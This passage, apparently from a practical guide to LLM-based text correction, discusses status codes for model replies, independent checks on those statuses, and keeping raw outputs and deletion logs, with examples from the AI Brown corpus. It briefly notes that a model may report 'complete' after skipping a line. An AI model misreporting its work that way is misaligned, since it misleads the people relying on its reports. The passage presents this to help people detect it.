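
The status should come from a short list that the prompt explains, so that the program can act on it without interpreting a sentence:

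- "complete" means that the model corrected the whole passage, and the program stores the text.
- "partial" means that something was missing or unreadable. The program stores the text with a flag, and a person reads the note.
- "uncertain" means that the passage is whole but at least one correction is a guess, which a person can check against the page.
- "failed" means that there is no correction. The program may put the source text in the book, but it records that it did so.

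The notes field should be empty when there is nothing to report. Otherwise the model may write notes such as "I fixed two spelling mistakes" in every reply, and the few that need attention will be hard to find. Even when the field is used well, someone has to read 2,000 notes if 2% of 100,000 paragraphs have a status other than "complete".

No published test seems to measure how accurately models assign such a status in text correction. A model may return "complete" after skipping a line, for the same reasons that it might leave out a comment. The program should therefore separately record the results of its own checks, such as whether the reply reached the token limit or is much shorter than the source. If any check fails, the program should treat the paragraph as unfinished, even if the model returned "complete". Checking a small random sample of the "complete" replies will show how often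 that status is wrong.

### Keeping the deleted text

To undo a filter's mistakes, the developer needs the deleted text, and running the model again may not reproduce it. Milička and Bednářová could fix the random seed, a number that makes sampling repeatable, only for OpenAI's models, so running their scripts again with the other models would produce different fables. Models can also become unavailable. OpenAI withdrew davinci-002, one of the base models behind the AI Brown corpus, in early 2025.

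Milička and colleagues publish both raw and cleaned versions of AI Brown and its Czech counterpart, AI Koditex, because preambles distort studies of vocabulary but are evidence for anyone studying the persona a model adopts. The raw files also include the probabilities of the chosen tokens and their alternatives where the interface supplied them. A separate folder holds the output of models whose Czech was too poor to use.

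The raw version also shows what is missing from the clean one. With ChatGPT's long system prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to continue 7.0% of the 500 English passages, but it refused none with a minimal prompt at the same temperature. Someone with only the cleaned texts would see that the first collection was smaller but not why. Some of the refusals cited content policy, so the missing texts probably aren't a random selection of topics.

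Milička and Bednářová used a simple script to delete introductory paragraphs and the suggested replies that the Bing prompt called for, such as "Can you write that as a poem instead?" They published the script and a list of the paragraphs it deleted. Readers can check the list for paragraphs that belonged to a fable, or for Claude's statement that it wasn't Sydney. The list doesn't include introductions the script missed, so checking recall requires the full texts.

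A library can keep the raw replies and log every deletion without using much storage. At 1,500 characters each, 100,000 raw replies take up about 150 megabytes before compression. For each deletion, the program can record the removed passage, the paragraph it came from and the rule that removed it. If the developer sorts these passages by frequency, they need to check "Here is the corrected text:" only once, even if it occurs 400 times. They can then spend most of their time on the passages that the filter deleted only once, which are the most likely to be part of the book.
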